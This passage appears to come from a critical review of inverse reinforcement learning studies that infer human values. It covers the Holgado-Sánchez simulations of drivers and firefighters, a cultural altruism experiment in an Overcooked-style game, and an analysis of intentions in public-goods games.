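Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the weights to the visit counts of the agent's true policy rather than to those in a sample of its behaviour. They could do this because they had created the policy. They acknowledge that an observer of a real person has to estimate the counts from the available trajectories.

### Drivers with different weights and the same routes

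The other simulation, Roadworld, uses the Shanghai map. Its road data come from a 2023 study of route choice by Zhao and Liang, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated the drivers.

Learning the grounding was easy here because the learner's inputs were the same quantities that defined the true rewards. To learn what sustainability means, the learner only had to give fuel a weight of 1 and the other two inputs weights of 0. With 7,000 comparisons for each value, the learned rewards ranked every test pair correctly under all ten sets of weights.

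The drivers' own weights were harder to recover. The table lists weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the learned rewards and weights together ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly.

| True weights | Recovered weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
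| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 99.6% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |
| 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.615, 0.007, 0.377 | 98.6% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row gives no weight to sustainability, but the estimate gives it 15 per cent of the total. She also gives efficiency twice as much weight as comfort, while the estimate gives them nearly equal weight. Yet in every repetition, the learned policy chose the same routes as the driver from every starting point, apart from ties.

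Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time are correlated, so different weights can lead to the same routes. For example, three of their drivers give comfort a weight of 0.33. One gives the rest to efficiency (travel time), another gives it to sustainability (fuel use), and the third splits it equally between the two. The three drivers' average totals differ by less than 1 per cent on every value, so an observer who saw only these averages could hardly tell a driver who ignores fuel use from one who ignores travel time.

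The correlation isn't perfect. Per unit of length, a tertiary road takes 3.5 times as long as a primary road but uses about 40 per cent less fuel. A driver's choice between a primary and a tertiary road of similar length therefore gives some evidence of how she weighs time against fuel. The ambiguity remains because too few of the simulated trips depend on such choices.

A real driver would probably leave even less evidence, because a commuter's log might contain a single trip, repeated every day. The simulated drivers all went to one destination, but they started from many points, and the learner had the visit counts for all of them.

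### What it means to rank 95 per cent of pairs correctly

The estimated weights for the driver in the second row are clearly wrong, but they still rank 95 per cent of random pairs of trips correctly because many pairs are easy to rank. If one trip uses more fuel, causes more discomfort and takes more time than another, any set of positive weights ranks it lower. This is common when trips differ in length, because all three are proportional to distance.

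The errors occur when the values conflict. Suppose two trips use the same amount of fuel, and the first scores 1 higher on efficiency but 1.5 lower on comfort. With the true weights, the first trip is better by

0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 1.5 ≈ 0.18

With the recovered weights, it is worse by about 0.16. These comparisons show which tradeoffs a driver would accept, but a random sample of pairs may contain few such comparisons.

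Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't report how many pairs a fixed guess, such as equal weights for everyone, would rank correctly. Without that baseline, the accuracy figures don't show how much the algorithm learned about each driver.

### Assumptions built into the simulations

In both simulations, all three assumptions of the model are true by construction, so we can't use the results to judge whether people's values are additive or their weights are constant.

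The simulated firefighters match the learner's model particularly closely because the researchers generated their partly random actions with the same soft-optimal formula that the learner uses to interpret behaviour. Real firefighters may make other kinds of mistakes.

The comparisons were also exact, whereas a human expert would give rounded and inconsistent grades. These tests show that the algorithms work in favourable conditions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear how far their results carry over to real data.

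### Learning the values of a society

In their paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for groups of agents with similar priorities. They expect such groups because people who share a culture tend to find similar things important. Their algorithm, SVSL-P, learns one grounding for the whole society and, for each group (or cluster), a set of weights and a policy that suits them.

1. Fit a first grounding and a first set of clusters to a fixed collection of comparisons.
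2. Act in the environment with the current policies and record the resulting trajectories.
3. At regular intervals, ask some of the agents about pairs of recorded trajectories. Each agent says which trajectory is better on each value, and which is better overall.
4. Assign each agent to the cluster whose weights best reproduce the agent's overall preferences.
5. Adjust the rewards and weights to fit the answers better, and improve the policies. Return to step 2.

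The new questions in step 3 matter because rewards that fit a fixed set of comparisons may fail on the trajectories a learned policy produces.

To evaluate the result, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from the share of pairs on which two rankings disagree. They use it to define three measures:

- Coherence is 1 minus the average disagreement between the learned ranking for a value and each agent's own ranking for that value.
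- Representativeness is 1 minus the average disagreement between each agent's overall ranking and that of the agent's cluster.
- Conciseness is the disagreement between the two most similar clusters. If it is close to 0, two of the clusters are nearly redundant.

Adding clusters tends to improve representativeness and reduce conciseness. The algorithm therefore looks for clusters that make the following ratio small:

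(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Since the denominator only varies between 1 and 2, the ratio depends mostly on representativeness.

### Fifteen firefighters and twenty-eight cars

The experiments tested the algorithm on a version of the firefighter simulation with 400 states and five actions, and on a simulated car. The car has to reach a destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy areas (comfort). The 15 firefighters had five different sets of weights among them, and the 28 cars had 14.

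Each agent's comparisons came from 200 trajectories. Four fifths of these followed a nearly optimal policy, and the rest were random. The researchers used half the comparisons for learning and held back the other half for testing.

The experiments compared SVSL-P with a version that stops after step 1 and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that learns rewards and policies for many sets of weights without forming clusters. PbMORL can query preferences under any weights, including weights that no agent holds. SVSL-P queries agents only about their own priorities and what they take each value to mean, which is more realistic when the agents are people.

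The table shows averages over ten runs. Utility loss is the most weighted reward an agent could lose by having to use the learned cluster policies instead of the best reference policies.

| Method | Representativeness | Coherence for each value | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Firefighters* | | *Professionalism, proximity* | |
| Step 1 only | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 46.65 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 1.24 |
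| SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.17 |
| *Cars* | | *Achievement, safety, comfort* | |
| Step 1 only | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 18.56 |
| PbMORL | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 1.78 |
| SVSL-P | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 1.52 |

SVSL-P did best on all the measures in the table. Its advantage is clear for the firefighters. For the cars, its lead over PbMORL in utility loss is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

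The results for step 1 alone show that a learned reward can rank trajectories well and still lead to bad policies. For the firefighters, this version predicted 91.5 per cent of the held-out preferences correctly, but the policies it led to had a loss of nearly 47 points in an environment where no step can earn more than 1. The held-out comparisons came from the same collection of trajectories as those used for learning, whereas a policy that maximises the learned reward can end up in situations where that reward is badly wrong.

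For the cars, SVSL-P predicted about 91 per cent of the agents' overall preferences, but its ranking for comfort disagreed with theirs on a quarter of pairs, compared with roughly half for guessing. A model can therefore predict what people prefer overall while being much less accurate about one of the values it uses to explain those preferences. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to make values explicit.

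The number of clusters is also hard to interpret. The firefighters had five sets of weights, but SVSL-P found four clusters in eight runs and five in the other two. It grouped the 14 sets of weights for the cars into four to six clusters. Some clusters ranked trajectories differently but led to the same policy, so an observer could not tell those clusters apart from their members' behavior alone. Among the firefighters, fewer than half of the clusters' weights produced a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, though most came close.

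All the simulated agents also shared one grounding, although the model doesn't require this. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much people can disagree about what safety means before a common grounding stops being useful.

In the car simulation, the researchers also discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step because the trips varied greatly in length. The alignments in that simulation are therefore not plain sums.

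### From simulated drivers to real ones

The same research group has applied a related method to real data, but only for one-time decisions. The group says that experiments with real data on sequences of decisions have yet to be done. Other researchers have fitted per-step rewards to people's behaviour, though usually for other purposes.

The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues is the closest real-world counterpart to Roadworld. The researchers chose the features, such as road types and turns, and assumed that drivers add them up. But a driver may mind the tenth left turn more or less than the first, even though the number of left turns on a route is a sum by definition. The study's comparison of models did not test the assumption, because every model scored a route by adding up costs.

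Unlike Roadworld, the study included a simple baseline, which predicted that every driver takes the fastest route. The learned weights matched only about six percentage points more of the distance than this baseline did, so travel time alone accounted for most of the routes' predictability.

The weights carried over to new test trips with other starting points and destinations in Pittsburgh. Because these trips took place on the same road network, they don't test whether the weights would still predict the drivers' routes in another city or after a major change to the roads.

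### Sharing onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to study altruism, which they describe as acting to benefit others even when it leaves oneself worse off. They recruited 300 adults in the United States online, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research suggested that Latinos in the United States tend to be more collectivistic, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

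Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. Each soup takes three onions and earns the cook who delivers it 10 points. The cook on the left is close to a supply of onions, while the cook on the right has to walk far to get them. Either cook can leave an onion for the other on a "cooperation bridge", but this takes time away from making soup.

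Each participant played three one-minute rounds with a partner who, unknown to them, was a computer program. In the first and third rounds, they had the easier side, and their partner called for help when it passed the bridge with empty hands. In the second round, they had the harder side, and the partner gave onions to only half of the participants.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (SD 0.28) and White participants 0.14 (SD 0.21). The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the spread within either group, so someone's group is a weak predictor of how much they will share. In the later rounds, the difference was not significant.

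The second round produced a clearer effect. Participants who had received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while those who had received none shared about as much as before. The kitchen and the rules were the same in both rounds, so a reward that depends only on the current state of the kitchen can't explain the change. The reward would have to depend on whether the participant had received help, or the weight on helping would have to change. Oliveira and colleagues' experiment illustrates why the choice of states matters, though they weren't testing additivity.

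### What the learned rewards measured

Oliveira and colleagues learned a separate reward function from each group's play. According to an earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), they chose the features by hand and used a neural network with maximum-entropy learning, as Wulfmeier and colleagues had done. Here too, the researchers assumed that rewards add up across steps.

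To measure how altruistic a learned reward is, they compare the steps people take when sharing an onion with the steps they take when cooking:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking

They first rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A higher ratio means the learned reward favours sharing more strongly. As a check, they trained one agent on data in which a player shares every onion and another on data in which a player shares none. These two agents had the highest and lowest ratios, as expected.

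The ratio uses average rewards per step, but an agent that maximises reward maximises the total. Suppose the rescaled rewards average 0.5 along a sharing trip and 0.6 along a cooking trip. The ratio is 0.83 whether the sharing trip takes three steps or twelve. But a player gives up far more soup by making a twelve-step detour, so someone who makes it is arguably more altruistic. The ratio can rank agents, but it doesn't measure how many points a player would give up to help, which the weights in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' model are supposed to express.

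A participant might also place an onion on the bridge in the hope of getting something in return, to stop the calls for help, or out of curiosity about what the bridge does. The learned reward combines these motives because they all lead to the same action.

Oliveira and colleagues report that the learned rewards generalise to variations of the cooking game and to a new task. In the new task, according to the University of Washington (2025), agents decided whether to donate some of their money to someone in need, and those trained on Latino participants' play were again more altruistic. These tests show that the difference between the trained agents carries over to new situations, but showing that the rewards predict people's behaviour would require the participants themselves to make the donation decision.

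This matters less if the aim is to build an agent that behaves more or less generously than another. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggests that a company could use such methods to adapt a model to a culture before deploying it there. The University of Washington says more research is needed on real-world situations, more cultural groups and competing values. Because the differences between groups are so small, adapting a model this way also risks treating a group's average as the values of everyone in it.

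### Changing intentions in public-goods games

In a public-goods game, players can cooperate by paying into a shared project. Suppose four players each receive 20 dollars per round, and each of them gets back 40 cents for every dollar that anyone contributes. A player who contributes 10 dollars gets only 4 back, but the group gets 16. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, yet each player earns more by keeping the money. In experiments, average contributions typically start well above zero and decline over time.

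*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in repeated games of this kind. Earlier studies had sorted players into types such as free riders and people who contribute if others do, but often left between a fifth and a third of players in a category such as "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues wanted to know whether these players' behaviour followed some pattern.

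The researchers first clustered players with similar trajectories, using each player's own contributions and the average contributions of the rest of their group. One player may stop contributing in round 4 and another in round 8, each just after the others in their group have stopped. Comparing these players round by round would make them look different. They therefore used dynamic time warping, a method that stretches or compresses the timelines so that similar rises and falls line up.

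They then fitted a model in which each player switches between two hidden intentions, one to cooperate and one to defect. They inferred the rewards from the players' choices, so they didn't have to decide beforehand how much people care about fairness or reciprocity. The model is similar to the one that Ke and colleagues fitted to mice.

The analysis recovered familiar types, including persistent cooperators and free riders. It also identified a group that the researchers call Switchers, who made up 21.4 per cent and often reversed their intentions.

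A method that estimates one fixed set of weights per person has trouble with players who change their behavior between rounds. If a player contributes everything in half of the rounds and nothing in the other half, an observer who fits a single reward to all the rounds will conclude that she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, even though she may care a great deal about one or the other in any given round.

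People can change their behaviour without changing what they want. Hausladen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 61.3 per cent of people were conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what others do. A conditional cooperator follows the same rule throughout, but what she wants will seem to keep changing if the observer's states leave out the other players' contributions. Some researchers also argue that many people cooperate because they misunderstand the game. If so, a model that explains every contribution by a reward will infer that confused players care about others, when they may not.

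Inverse Q-learning, the method behind the model, assumes that a player with a given intention tries to earn a high total of per-step rewards. Like the other studies of people, this one assumes additivity rather than showing it. To check that the types are stable, Hausladen and colleagues repeated the grouping 100 times, each time with 80 per cent of the participants. This tests whether the types depend on who was in the sample, but not whether someone who switches in this game would also switch in a different one.

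Hausladen and colleagues conclude that because Switchers' defections are often brief, other players can sometimes keep cooperation going by waiting instead of retaliating. Players can use this advice without knowing why Switchers defect, as long as Switchers often return to cooperating when others are patient.
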